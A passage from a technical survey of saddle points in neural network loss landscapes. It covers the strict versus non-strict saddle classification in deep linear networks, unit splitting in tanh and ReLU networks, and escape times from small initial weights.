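Wider networks behave the same way when all their weights are zero. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (Innocenti, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the Hessian at this point. With one hidden layer, its non-zero eigenvalues are plus and minus the singular values of the matrix of average input-target products. With more hidden layers, the Hessian is zero, and the descent order rises by one with each additional layer.

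### From one hidden layer to many

The study of these landscapes began with Baldi and Hornik's *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989). They showed that every local minimum of the squared loss is global in linear networks with one hidden layer, which have two weight matrices. Their result assumed as many outputs as inputs and a hidden layer narrower than both, as in an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. They stated without proof that deeper linear networks have no bad local minima either.

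In a conference paper from the same period, Pierre Baldi warned that the large number of saddles could cause problems for simple gradient descent, and that saddles with lower loss are harder to leave because fewer directions lead out of them.

The conjecture about deeper networks remained unproven until Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved it for any depth and any layer widths, showing that every critical point of the squared loss is either a global minimum or a saddle. Kawaguchi also proved that all saddles are strict with one hidden layer, but that networks with two or more hidden layers have saddles whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. These non-strict saddles made the proof harder. With one hidden layer, it is enough to find negative curvature at every critical point that is not a global minimum. This strategy fails in deeper networks because non-strict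 saddles have no negative curvature.

Kawaguchi also gave a partial test, which shows that a saddle is strict if the product of all the matrices between the first and the last has the largest rank that the hidden layers allow. In the chain of three weights, this product is the middle weight. The test therefore shows that (0, a, 0) is strict, but it doesn't apply to (a, 0, 0) or (0, 0, a), where the curvature is equally negative.

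### What the network has learned at a critical point

Achour and colleagues found a complete test in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*. Their network has h weight matrices, and its loss is

L = ‖Wₕ ⋯ W₁X − Y‖²

where the columns of X are the training inputs, the columns of Y are the targets, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Ordinary linear regression would map inputs to outputs with the matrix B = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, which gives the lowest loss that any linear map can reach. Let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of Σ = (BX)(BX)ᵀ, with eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ > …. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the sum of the squared fitted outputs along the direction uᵢ, so it measures how much of the targets the regression explains in that direction.

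The theorem needs four conditions on the data:

- There are at least as many inputs as outputs, and at least as many training examples as inputs.
- XXᵀ is invertible.
- XYᵀ has full rank.
- The eigenvalues of Σ are all different.

Kawaguchi used these assumptions, which place no restriction on the hidden layers. If the first condition holds, data with some randomness in every entry will almost always satisfy the other three. Real datasets can still violate them. For example, the corner pixels of the MNIST digits are black in every image, which makes XXᵀ singular unless those inputs are removed.

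At any critical point, the product Wₕ ⋯ W₁ equals B projected onto the span of some subset S of the directions uᵢ. In other words, the network has learned some components of the regression completely and the others not at all. The loss there is

L = ‖Y‖² − (the sum of λᵢ over all i in S)

The rank r of the product is the number of components in S. It can't exceed q, the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input and output layers. Every subset of up to q components belongs to some critical point.

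Suppose a network has two outputs, with λ₁ = 4, λ₂ = 1 and ‖Y‖² = 6, and every layer is at least two units wide. Its critical points then have four possible losses. The loss is 6 if the network has learned neither component, 5 if it has learned only the second, 2 if it has learned only the first, and 1 at the global minimum, where it has learned both.

At any depth, every saddle at loss 5 is strict. The network there has learned the smaller component, and rotating its learned direction by a small angle θ from u₂ towards u₁ raises the explained amount from λ₂ to λ₂cos²θ + λ₁sin²θ. The loss falls by about 3θ², and because this decrease is quadratic in θ, the curvature is negative. The same rotation lowers the loss in this way whenever S leaves out a component and includes a smaller one. At a non-strict saddle, the network must therefore have learned exactly the r largest components.

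At losses 6 and 2, no such swap is possible, and the loss can fall only if the product gains rank. The individual matrices determine whether the loss can fall at second order.

### The rank condition

Arrange the weight matrices in a circle, with XYᵀ closing the gap between W₁ and Wₕ. Remove two of them, Wᵢ and Wⱼ, with i > j. This leaves two stretches of the circle, which Achour and colleagues call complementary blocks:

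inner block: Wᵢ₋₁ ⋯ Wⱼ₊₁

outer block: Wⱼ₋₁ ⋯ W₁ XYᵀ Wₕ ⋯ Wᵢ₊₁

If Wᵢ and Wⱼ are neighbours, the inner block is the identity matrix. If they are the last and first matrices, the outer block is XYᵀ alone. At a critical point, each block has rank at least r. The pair is "tightened" if at least one of its two blocks has rank exactly r, and the critical point is tightened if every pair is. The classification is then complete:

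| Learned components | Rank r | Tightened? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| the r largest | r = q | does not matter | global minimum |
| any other set | any | does not matter | strict saddle |
| the r largest | r < q | no | strict saddle |
| the r largest | r < q | yes | non-strict saddle |

The reason is easiest to see at r = 0, where the product of all the matrices is zero and the network outputs nothing. Change Wᵢ by tVᵢ and Wⱼ by tVⱼ, for a small number t. The coefficient of t² in the loss is

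‖first-order change of the outputs‖² − 2 trace(Vᵢ · inner block · Vⱼ · outer block)

Only the trace can make the second-order coefficient negative. The trace is zero when only one matrix changes, so the loss can decrease at second order only if two matrices change together. If one of the two blocks is zero, the trace is zero for every choice of Vᵢ and Vⱼ. If this holds for every pair, the coefficient is a square even when all the matrices change at once, so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

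If both blocks are non-zero for some pair, Achour and colleagues choose Vᵢ and Vⱼ so that the coefficient is aβ² + cβ, where β is a free number, a ≥ 0 and c ≠ 0. This is negative for a small β with the opposite sign to c, so the saddle is strict.

When r > 0, we must also account for changes to the components already learned. At a tightened point, the squared first-order change contributes ‖A₃‖² + ‖A₄‖², where the matrices A₃ and A₄ depend on the perturbation, plus other terms that are never negative. The pairs contribute −2⟨A₃, A₄⟩, where ⟨A₃, A₄⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The terms in A₃ and A₄ sum to ‖A₃ − A₄‖², which is never negative.

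### Why three matrices of rank r are enough

Often a simpler test can replace checking all the pairs. If the network has learned the r largest components, with r < q, and three of its weight matrices have rank r, the saddle is non-strict. Removing any two matrices from the circle leaves at least one of those three in a block. A product's rank cannot exceed the rank of any of its factors, so that block has rank at most r. It also has rank at least r, so the pair is tightened.

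In the scalar chains, r is 0 at every saddle, and the rank-0 matrices are the zero weights. At the origin of the three-weight chain, removing any two weights leaves a zero in one block, so the origin is non-strict. At (a, 0, 0), removing the two zero weights leaves an inner block of 1 and an outer block of a, both nonzero, so the saddle is strict, as the Hessian showed. With only two weights, removing both leaves 1 and XYᵀ, so no saddle can be tightened. The same argument covers wide networks with one hidden layer, because their two blocks, the identity and XYᵀ, both have rank at least q.

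The three-matrix test is exact for scalar chains because a product of non-zero numbers is never zero, but non-zero matrices can multiply to zero. In a four-layer network with W₁ = W₄ = 0, W₂ = diag(1, 0) and W₃ = diag(0, 1), only two of the matrices have rank 0, but W₃W₂ is also zero. Every pair is therefore tightened, and the saddle is non-strict.

Multiplying one weight matrix by an invertible matrix and its neighbour by the inverse changes the basis of a hidden layer but not the network's output. Achour and colleagues prove that this also preserves the type of a critical point, but it can change the strength of the curvature. In the scalar chain, dividing w₁ by 100 and multiplying w₂ by 100 moves the saddle (1, 0, 0) to (0.01, 0, 0) and weakens its negative curvature a hundredfold. The classification alone therefore does not determine escape times.

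### An experiment with Adam

Achour and colleagues tested how much the distinction between strict and non-strict saddles matters on a network with five weight matrices, 10 inputs, 4 outputs and hidden layers of width 10. The data were 100 random input vectors with unrelated random targets. All runs started near a saddle where the network had learned the two largest components, so runs on the same data started at nearly the same loss. The three middle matrices were identity matrices at the strict saddle, while at the non-strict saddle they had ones in the first two diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere.

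The starting noise in each matrix was about 10% of that matrix's norm. The optimiser was Adam with default settings. Adam is a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. The escape epoch was the first pass through the data after which the loss had fallen by more than λ₃/2, half the reduction in loss from learning the third component.

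Across 10,000 runs for each type of saddle, Adam left the strict saddle quickly but usually needed many more epochs to leave the non-strict one. The paper plots the escape epochs as histograms without giving averages, so the difference is clear but its exact size is not. The result is still informative because the slowdown appeared even though Adam enlarges steps where gradients have been small and the runs did not start especially close to the saddles.

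The design widens the gap between the two saddles. The descent order is 5 at the non-strict saddle, where the blocks that could carry a third component are zero in all five weight matrices, and 2 at the strict saddle, where those blocks are zero only in the first and last matrices. Zeroing the blocks in the first, the last and just one middle matrix would have given a non-strict saddle of order 3, which is closer to the strict case.

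The noise also differs between the two saddles. An identity matrix of size 10 has norm √10, and the version with only two ones has norm √2, so a 10% perturbation of the middle matrices is 2.2 times smaller in absolute terms at the non-strict saddle. That alone lengthens the time spent near the saddle. The experiment shows that a very flat saddle can delay even Adam, but it does not isolate the effect of losing the negative eigenvalue.

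### Low-rank fits and implicit regularisation

At a non-strict saddle, the network has learned the r largest components, so the product Wₕ ⋯ W₁ is the best linear fit of rank r or lower. Bubacarr Bah and colleagues had established this earlier. There is one such fit for each r from 0 to q − 1, so the non-strict saddles of a network with at least three matrices have only q different loss values. In the example with losses 6, 5, 2 and 1, they occur at 6 and 2.

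The converse does not hold, because for every r below q, a network with three or more matrices has both strict and non-strict saddles at the best fit of rank r. If such a network stalls at a low-rank fit, the fit alone does not show which kind of saddle it is near. With two matrices, all of these saddles are strict.

Deep linear networks that start from small weights often learn the components one at a time, from the largest to the smallest, with a plateau before each. Their outputs pass close to the best fits of rank 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is an example of implicit regularisation, the tendency of training to favour simple solutions although the loss contains no term that rewards simplicity. It does not require non-strict saddles. Gauthier Gidel and colleagues proved in 2019 that gradient descent with small steps and vanishing initial weights behaves this way with only two matrices, where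 every saddle is strict.

Depth seems to change how small the initial weights must be for step-by-step learning. In a toy model, Daniel Gissin and colleagues found in 2019 that the weights must be exponentially small with two layers, but only polynomially small with three or more. Achour and colleagues suggest that non-strict saddles explain this, and distinguish "light" implicit regularisation near strict saddles from "strong" regularisation near non-strict ones. Escape times support this explanation, because shrinking the initial weights makes escape times grow much faster at higher descent orders.

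Training from small weights is drawn towards non-strict saddles, though the classification alone cannot show this. Achour and colleagues expect non-strict saddles to be much rarer than strict ones, and in the scalar chains the non-strict saddles form a set of one dimension less. Gradient flow keeps the matrix Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ constant for each pair of neighbouring layers. If these matrices all start at zero, a condition called balanced initialisation, all the weight matrices have the same rank at any moment. With balanced initialisation and three or more layers, any saddle that the flow reaches with the r largest components learned is therefore tightened, and so non-strict.

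Random weights of small order ε are nearly balanced, because the conserved matrices are of order ε². Wendin and Altafini's survey, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), reports that the singular values of the layers then stay nearly identical throughout training. The nearest saddle may still be strict, like (ε, 0, 0) in the three-weight chain, but its negative curvature is only ε, so it helps little with escape.

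This kind of implicit regularisation lasts only as long as the plateau, unless training stops there. Bah and colleagues proved that gradient flow converges from almost every starting point to a best fit of some rank, but they could not exclude ranks below q. In an earlier version of their paper, Achour and colleagues therefore considered a long-term form of this regularisation, in which training never leaves a non-strict saddle. In slides from March 2025, they still listed the set of starting points that lead to such saddles as an open problem. A low-rank fit predicts new data well if the components it leaves out are mostly noise, but poorly if they matter.

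Gradient descent provably avoids these saddles in some networks. Simon Du and Wei Hu showed in 2019 that gradient descent on a sufficiently wide deep linear network, started from standard random weights, reaches a global minimum with high probability. In their proof, the smallest singular value of Wₕ ⋯ W₂ stays above a positive bound at every step. Achour and colleagues deduce that gradient descent meets no non-strict saddle. The bound also excludes strict saddles. The gradient with respect to W₁ is 2(Wₕ ⋯ W₂)ᵀ(Wₕ ⋯ W₁XXᵀ − YXᵀ). When Wₕ ⋯ W₂ has full rank in a network this wide, this gradient vanishes only if Wₕ ⋯ W₁ equals the regression matrix B. Every critical point in the region that training crosses is therefore a global minimum.

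## Do networks with nonlinear activations have non-strict saddles?

Linear networks with one hidden layer have only strict saddles, but smooth nonlinear networks of the same depth can have non-strict ones. Copying a hidden unit of a smaller trained network is enough to produce them, but when the network has several outputs, copying usually gives only strict saddles. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output, the loss always decreases to second order along some path from each saddle.

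### Splitting a hidden unit

A hidden unit turns an input x into σ(w·x), where w holds its incoming weights and σ is the activation function, for example tanh. (A bias counts as an incoming weight from an input that always equals 1.) A network with one hidden layer and one output multiplies the value of each unit by an outgoing weight a and adds up the results. Let the loss be ½Σeₖ², where eₖ is the output minus the target on training example k. At a local minimum, every unit with a ≠ 0 satisfies

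Σ eₖ σ(w·xₖ) = 0 and Σ eₖ σ′(w·xₖ) xₖ = 0

because the derivatives with respect to a and w are zero.

If we replace one unit with two copies that keep its incoming weights w and split its outgoing weights a into μa and (1 − μ)a, the outputs stay the same, and the two equations imply that the gradient of the larger network is also zero. This holds for every real μ, so one minimum of the smaller network becomes a line of critical points of the larger one.

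To find the curvature, pull the copies apart by a vector s, moving the first to w + (1 − μ)s and the second to w − μs. The first-order changes in the output cancel. The second-order changes add up with the factor μ(1 − μ)² + (1 − μ)μ² = μ(1 − μ), so the loss changes by

½ μ(1 − μ) sᵀAs, with A = a Σ eₖ σ″(w·xₖ) xₖxₖᵀ

plus terms of higher order in s. The remaining directions either run along the line, where the loss is constant, or reproduce changes that the smaller network could make, which have no negative curvature at its minimum. Only the separation of the copies can therefore add negative curvature, and its sign depends on A and μ:

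| Eigenvalues of A | μ between 0 and 1 | μ below 0 or above 1 | μ = 0 or μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all positive | local minima | strict saddles | non-strict saddles |
| all negative | strict saddles | local minima | non-strict saddles |
| some of each sign | strict saddles | strict saddles | non-strict saddles |

*Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) proved this division into minima and saddles for tanh networks when the smaller network's Hessian has only positive eigenvalues. The theorem classifies the points at μ = 0 and μ = 1 simply as saddles. The paper also gave the first general proof that such networks can have local minima that are not global, which had been disputed even for tiny examples.

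Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, dropped the condition on the Hessian. Starting from any local minimum with non-zero loss, they prove that the points at μ = 0 and μ = 1 are saddles whenever A, which they call the inner Hessian, is not the zero matrix. This holds even when some eigenvalues of A are zero. They also prove that splitting a unit at a saddle of the smaller network gives only saddles.

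### The cubic term at the ends of the line

At μ = 0 the first copy has no outgoing weight, so moving its incoming weights does nothing by itself. The Hessian has no negative eigenvalue there. But suppose the first copy also receives a small share p of the outgoing weight a, taken from the second copy, while its incoming weights move by s. To leading order, the loss then changes by

½ p sᵀAs

This term is cubic, because p and s are both small. If A is not zero, some s makes sᵀAs non-zero, and a share p of the opposite sign lowers the loss. The point is therefore a non-strict saddle of descent order 3, and so is the point at μ = 1, by symmetry.

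A small case can be checked by hand. With inputs 1, 2 and 3 and targets of about 0.650, 1.359 and 0.698, a single tanh unit has a local minimum at a = 1 and w = 1, where A = 0.091. Splitting the unit at μ = 0 gives one copy with outgoing weight 0 and another with outgoing weight 1. Changing the outgoing weights to −0.1 and 1.1, and the first copy's incoming weight to 1.1, lowers the loss by about 0.00003. Changes a tenth as large lower it by about 0.00000004.

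Gradient methods also escape slowly from the neighbouring strict saddles on the line, because the negative curvature there is proportional to μ(1 − μ) and shrinks to zero towards the ends. The same happens on the three lines of saddles in the three-weight linear network.

Gradient flow is still unlikely to converge to one of these ends. Let α be the small outgoing weight of the first copy near μ = 0, and let s be that copy's displacement from the second. To leading order, the flow keeps ‖s‖² − 4α² constant. Both terms vanish at the end of the line, so only runs with ‖s‖ = 2|α| can converge to it, and their starting points form a set of zero volume.

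Where the runs go instead depends on A. If all eigenvalues of A are positive, runs with ‖s‖ < 2|α| and a positive share settle on the neighbouring segment of minima, and other typical runs leave. A run at distance δ from the saddle takes time of order 1/δ to leave, as at other saddles of order 3. This calculation ignores higher-order terms, so it is a guide to typical behaviour rather than a proof.

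Fukumizu and Amari proposed a different explanation for long plateaus. A segment of local minima attracts the weights, and the noise from presenting examples one at a time then moves them randomly along it. The loss hardly changes until the weights happen to reach an end of the segment, where they can escape. In this account, the plateau lasts because the random walk is slow, and the flatness of the saddle at the end causes only part of the delay.

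### How often training meets these lines

Some training runs of very small networks end on the stable segments. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one to five hidden units on a regression task with two inputs. When the networks had no biases, 10% to 30% of runs converged to a point with duplicated units. They also computed the Hessian along one of the lines and found that several eigenvalues cross zero together at μ = 0 and μ = 1, as expected from the factor μ(1 − μ).

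Adding biases removed almost all of the stable segments. A likely reason is that each additional incoming weight adds an eigenvalue to A, and a stable segment requires all of A's eigenvalues to have the same sign. The non-strict saddles at the ends remain even without stable segments, because they need only a non-zero A.

There are a great many of these lines. A 2021 theorem by Berfin Şimşek and colleagues, restated by Maleknia and Sato (2026) in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, applies to a critical point of a network with r units that no smaller network can reproduce. In a network with m units, that point gives rise to separate flat sets of critical points, each of dimension m − r, with one set for every way of assigning the m units to the r originals so that each original has at least one copy. Going from two units to three gives 6 lines, and going from nine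 to ten gives about 16 million.

With three or more copies of one unit, the non-strict saddles also form continuous families. If all the eigenvalues of A are positive, three copies give a local minimum whenever all three shares of the outgoing weight are positive. These minima fill the interior of a triangle, and its edges, where at least one share is zero, consist of non-strict saddles.

These counts do not measure how likely training is to come near such a point. Martinelli and colleagues found that many runs instead enter what they call *channels to infinity*, which run almost parallel to the lines. In a channel, the incoming weights of two units approach each other while their outgoing weights grow without bound, with opposite signs. If the distance between the incoming weights is 2ε, the slope of the loss along the channel shrinks like ε³. Training can therefore seem to have stopped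 at a flat minimum when there is no critical point nearby. Finding two almost identical units in a stalled network thus does not show that a saddle caused the stall.

### Units that contribute nothing

A unit in a network can be redundant in two main ways. It can have the same incoming weights as another unit, or its outgoing weight can be zero. Haikun Wei and colleagues, who analysed learning near such points in 2008, called the first case an overlap singularity and the second an elimination singularity. Both are called singularities because some changes to the weights there leave the network's function unchanged. These points are not necessarily critical points of the loss.

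For a unit with zero outgoing weight and incoming weights u, the relevant quantity is

g(u) = Σ eₖ σ(u·xₖ)

which measures how strongly the unit's values go along with the errors of the rest of the network. If g(u) is not zero, changing the outgoing weight lowers the loss at first order, so the point isn't critical. If g(u) is zero but its gradient is not, changing the incoming and outgoing weights together lowers the loss at second order, and the point is a strict saddle.

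A non-strict saddle of this kind requires both g and its gradient to vanish. That would be a coincidence for arbitrary u, but the two equations for a minimum guarantee it when u equals the incoming weights of an existing unit. An overlap singularity and an elimination singularity meet at each end of the line.

Fukumizu and Amari found another family of critical points, in which a unit has zero outgoing weight and all its incoming weights except the bias are zero. They proved that these are always saddles. If the activation has non-zero slope, the gradient of g there is proportional to Σeₖxₖ. Nothing in the smaller network generally forces this sum to be zero, so these saddles are usually strict.

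### Several outputs usually restore negative curvature

With several outputs, each unit has a vector of outgoing weights, and the condition on its incoming weights is weaker. The sum Σeₖσ′(w·xₖ)xₖ must be zero when eₖ is the sum of the output errors weighted by the unit's outgoing weights, but the sums for individual outputs can still be non-zero.

This creates a new way down. Take a vector δ of outgoing weight away from one copy and give it to the other, and separate their incoming weights by s. To second order, the loss changes by

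½ μ(1 − μ) sᵀAs + δᵀBs

where row j of the matrix B is the sum for output j. There is no δ² term to oppose the second term, so if B is not zero, a suitable δ makes the total negative for every μ. The whole line then consists of strict saddles, including its ends.

The same argument applies to any hidden layer of a deep network that feeds several units in the next layer, with eₖ replaced by the errors propagated back to those units. Petzka and Sminchisescu extended Fukumizu and Amari's construction to deep networks in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018). Martinelli and colleagues cite this paper as a theoretical reason to expect few stable segments in networks with several layers or outputs. A deep network with a single output can still have the non-strict saddles described above in its last hidden layer, because B is zero there. Splitting usually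 won't produce them in a classifier with many outputs.

### ReLU and saddles without a Hessian

The ReLU activation is zero for negative inputs and equal to its input for positive ones. Its slope jumps at zero, so with finitely many training examples the loss has kinks wherever w·xₖ = 0 for a unit with non-zero outgoing weight. At a kink the gradient and the Hessian may not exist. Training often reaches these kinks, even though they have zero volume.

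*Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) therefore replaces the usual notion of a critical point with that of a directional stationary point, from which the loss does not fall at first order in any direction. Zero is such a point for |x| but not for −|x|, which matches the behaviour of gradient descent. Other common definitions for functions with kinks do not distinguish between the two functions at zero.

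Wu and colleagues then look for *escape neurons*. In a network with one output, an escape neuron is a hidden unit that has zero outgoing weight and for which rotating the incoming weight vector would change g at first order. They prove that, for one hidden layer and squared loss, a stationary point without escape neurons is a local minimum. With one output, the converse also holds, so a stationary point with even one escape neuron is not a local minimum.

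They also prove that in a one-output network, every stationary point that is not a minimum has a straight direction along which the loss falls quadratically with distance. These saddles behave like strict ones even where the Hessian does not exist. This is because g is a sum of pieces that are each linear in u, so close to any point and along any direction, g either changes at first order or does not change at all. The quadratic variation that produced the cubic term for tanh therefore cannot occur.

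The outcome of splitting a ReLU unit at a minimum therefore depends on whether the unit lies on a kink. If it is away from the kinks, the inner Hessian is zero and every point on the line is also a local minimum. If it lies on a kink and turning it raises the loss at first order in some direction, the copies form a minimum only when all their shares are positive. Turning a copy with a negative share in that direction lowers the loss at first order, so the point is no longer stationary.

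An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that these second-order saddles can still cause long plateaus. They trained 50 ReLU units on five examples, starting from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.000005. With a step size of 0.001, gradient descent left one saddle after about 42,000 steps and a second after about 152,000. A third plateau lasted until the run ended at 500,000 steps. No escape neurons remained there, so the theorem implies that it was a minimum. Consistent with this, small random changes to the weights never lowered the loss.

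The first two departures happened when units with very small weights grew. Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with one output and vanishing initial weights, any saddle that gradient flow approaches contains a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Such runs therefore don't approach saddles with a zero outgoing weight and non-zero incoming weights, although these exist elsewhere in the landscape.

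### Does gradient descent avoid the saddles of ReLU networks?

The avoidance theorems for strict saddles assume a smooth loss, so they don't automatically apply to nonsmooth ones. *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2022) proves a version of the centre-stable manifold theorem with weaker requirements. The derivative of the gradient-descent map may be singular at the saddle, as long as it is invertible at almost every other point. The theorem still requires an expanding direction at the saddle.

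They apply it to networks with one hidden layer, one input and one output that learn a straight line on an interval. Their loss is an integral over the interval, which smooths out many of the kinks. An existing classification of the critical points shows that most saddles of this loss have negative curvature, and gradient descent avoids those saddles from almost every starting point.

A second theorem covers networks with an even number N of hidden units. For almost every step size and starting point, if gradient descent converges and its final loss is below

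(slope)² × (length of the interval)³ / (12(N − 1)⁴)

then the final loss is zero. Without the factor (N − 1)⁴, this threshold is the loss of the best constant function. For ten units it is 6,561 times smaller, so training must already have come very close to the target for the guarantee to apply. The theorem also does not prove that gradient descent converges.

A stronger result exists for two ReLU units. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) study a network trained to reproduce the sum of two other ReLU units, whose weight vectors have length one and form an angle of at most 90 degrees. The inputs are Gaussian, the loss is averaged over all of them, and the outgoing weights are fixed at 1. They show that every critical point with two non-zero weight vectors is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. This settles a 2017 conjecture by Yuandong Tian for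 these angles.

When both units start with small weights, they typically first turn towards the direction halfway between the two target vectors. They grow along it until they nearly coincide at a saddle, then separate, one towards each target. If the targets are at right angles, the most negative curvature at this saddle is about −0.60, along the direction that separates the units within the plane of the targets. The curvature is half that along any direction that separates them perpendicular to the plane.

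Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. They also show that the time until the units separate grows only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink or the input dimension rises. This second result requires further conditions on the starting point, which hold with constant probability when the initial weights are Gaussian and sufficiently small. At right angles, their formula gives about 1.6 extra time units when the initial weights are ten times smaller, and 1.2 when the inputs have ten times as many dimensions. In this model the two units come together at a saddle, but without the much longer delay that a non-strict saddle would cause.

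### A tanh network that passes near singular regions

Maleknia and Sato use smooth units in a network with two tanh units, one input and no biases. The target is 2 tanh(x), which a single unit can represent. They trained the network on 100 examples for two million steps, once with exact targets and once after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

The two runs were almost identical early on. In both, the weights first approached a singular region and the loss plateaued. The weights then moved slowly near the set of weights that compute the true function. With noisy targets, they eventually left this near-optimal region and settled on a solution that overfits the noise.

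When there is noise, the weights that compute the true function are almost surely not critical points of the training loss, as Maleknia and Sato's own proposition shows, although they describe the near-optimal region in this case as consisting of saddles. Saddles do lie close by, on the line obtained by splitting the best single-unit fit to the noisy data. The errors on that line are mostly noise, so A is likely to be small and the curvature weak, which would explain the slow progress.

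They also conclude that almost every run ends at an overfitting solution, but their theorem shows only that the best fit is unique up to symmetry, with high probability under its assumptions. It does not show that gradient descent reaches that fit, and the result by Fukumizu and Amari suggests otherwise. With one input and no biases, A is a single number, so unless it is zero, part of the line consists of local minima. These minima attract a region of starting points with positive volume and have a higher loss than the best two-unit fit. The experiment illustrates one route that training can take, but it does not show that nearly all runs take it.

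### What remains unclassified

The complete results cover only small or special families. *Critical Points of Neural Networks* (2017) gives the form of every critical point for nonlinear networks with a single hidden unit, and shows that ReLU networks can have local minima that are not global. Wu and colleagues can distinguish minima from other stationary points in networks with one hidden layer and one output. Ding and colleagues classify critical points that come from splitting a unit, but a smooth network can have others that arise differently, as Fukumizu and Amari noted.

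General deep nonlinear networks appear to have no counterpart to the rank condition that Achour and colleagues found for deep linear ones. Wu and colleagues expect their method to extend to more layers, but the proof would have to control additional higher-order terms. The saddle at zero weights in deep smooth networks is much better understood, because its descent order follows directly from the number of layers.

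## How long do deep networks stay near the saddle at zero weights?

Training that starts from small weights begins near a saddle, and the time it takes to leave depends mainly on how many layers have small weights. If r layers have weights of typical size ε, escape takes time of order ln(1/ε) for r = 2 and ε^(−(r−2)) for r ≥ 3. Researchers proved this first for deep linear networks and then, in 2026, for a class of smooth nonlinear networks.

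### Why the gradient is so small

A layer's gain is the factor by which it multiplies the size of a signal passing through it. The gradient for one layer multiplies together the signal arriving from the earlier layers, the error at the output, and the sensitivity of the output to changes in this layer. The signal is scaled by the gains of the earlier layers and the sensitivity by those of the later ones, so the gradient is scaled by every gain except the layer's own. If all gains are 0.1, and the inputs and errors are of order one, the gradient is about 0.1 with two layers, 0.001 with four and 0.00001 with six.

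The delay depends on the size of this gradient relative to the weights it changes, a ratio of about ε^(L−2) for L layers of gain ε. With two layers, the ratio does not depend on ε, so the weights grow exponentially from the start. With more layers, the relative growth rate shrinks as ε shrinks.

Jacot and colleagues worked out how small the weights must be for a deep linear network to start near a saddle. They draw every weight from a Gaussian with variance m^(−γ), where m is the width of the hidden layers. As m grows, the initial weights get closer to a saddle if γ is above 1 and to a global minimum if γ is below 1. In their experiments with four layers and widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, plateaus grew longer with width for γ above 1 and disappeared for γ below 1.

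With three or more layers, the saddle nearest the starting point may be a strict saddle with weak negative curvature rather than the origin, as in the three-weight chain. In a four-layer network of width 1,000, with ten inputs, ten outputs and γ = 2, a typical starting point is about 1.4 from the origin but only about 0.14 from the strict saddle obtained by setting only the first and last matrices to zero. The negative curvature at that saddle is proportional to the product of the two middle matrices, and the largest singular value of this product is only about 0.003.

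### Escape from zero in deep linear networks

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the training equations of deep linear networks in 2014 for specially chosen starting weights. From such a start, each singular component of the input-target correlation matrix evolves separately. In a two-layer network with uncorrelated inputs of variance one, the learned strength u of a component with final strength s obeys

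du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The solution is an S-shaped curve. Starting from u = 0.0001, a component of strength 3 reaches half its final value at time 1.7, and one of strength 1 does so at time 4.6.

Jacot and colleagues found that the escape time for random Gaussian weights is of order ln(1/ε) for two layers and ε^(−(L−2)) for L ≥ 3. Along the fastest way out, the norm of the whole weight vector grows at a rate of s\* times its own (L−1)-th power, where s\* is the largest singular value of the input-target correlation divided by L^((L−2)/2). The divisor appears because the norm is spread over all the layers, and it equals 4 for four layers and 36 for six.

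### Only the small layers set the exponent

Rawal and DeWeese extended these results to smooth nonlinear networks in which only some layers start small. Their network has L layers, no biases and one output. The activation must be zero at zero and have positive slope there, as tanh, GELU and SiLU do. The first r layers start with gains of order ε, and the others with gains of order one. The network has escaped when the geometric mean of the r small gains reaches a fixed small threshold ϑ. They prove that this takes a time of order

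- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r ≥ 3.

Here Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average over the data of the target y times the input x. It measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs.

The total depth L affects only the constant factor in the escape time. The critical points near the start explain why. If the first r matrices are zero and the rest are not, every gradient vanishes when r ≥ 2. As in the scalar chains of the linear case, the descent order there is r, so the saddle is strict for r = 2 and non-strict for r ≥ 3. With r = 1 there is no critical point nearby, because the gradient for the one small layer contains only gains of order one.

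### The balance law and its defect

The proof has to show that the small layers grow together before it can reduce the whole network to one growing number. In a linear network they do, because doubling one layer's weights changes the output exactly as doubling the next layer's weights would. Gradient flow therefore changes the squared norms of neighbouring layers at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant.

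A curved activation σ breaks this equality. Scaling the earlier layer changes the argument of σ, while scaling the later one multiplies its result. To first order, the two effects differ by

φ(z) = zσ′(z) − σ(z)

where z is the input to a hidden unit. Rawal and DeWeese prove that, for any smooth activation and any differentiable loss,

d/dt (‖Wₗ₊₁‖² − ‖Wₗ‖²) = 2 E[ξ · φ(z)]

where ξ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs of the hidden units in layer ℓ. For a linear activation φ is zero, which gives back the conservation law. For tanh it is about −⅔z³, or −0.00066 at z = 0.1, and for GELU it is about 0.4z².

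The tiny defect doesn't add up to much here, even over a long plateau, because it is multiplied by the same small gradients that make the plateau long. By the time the layers have grown noticeably, the accumulated imbalance is still small compared with their squared norms.

Equal norms are not enough, since a layer might be large only in directions that the signal does not use. The proof therefore uses a matrix version of the law, under which Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ − WₗWₗᵀ is also nearly conserved. The output directions in which one layer grows are then also the input directions in which the next layer grows.

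### Feedback between the first layer and the output

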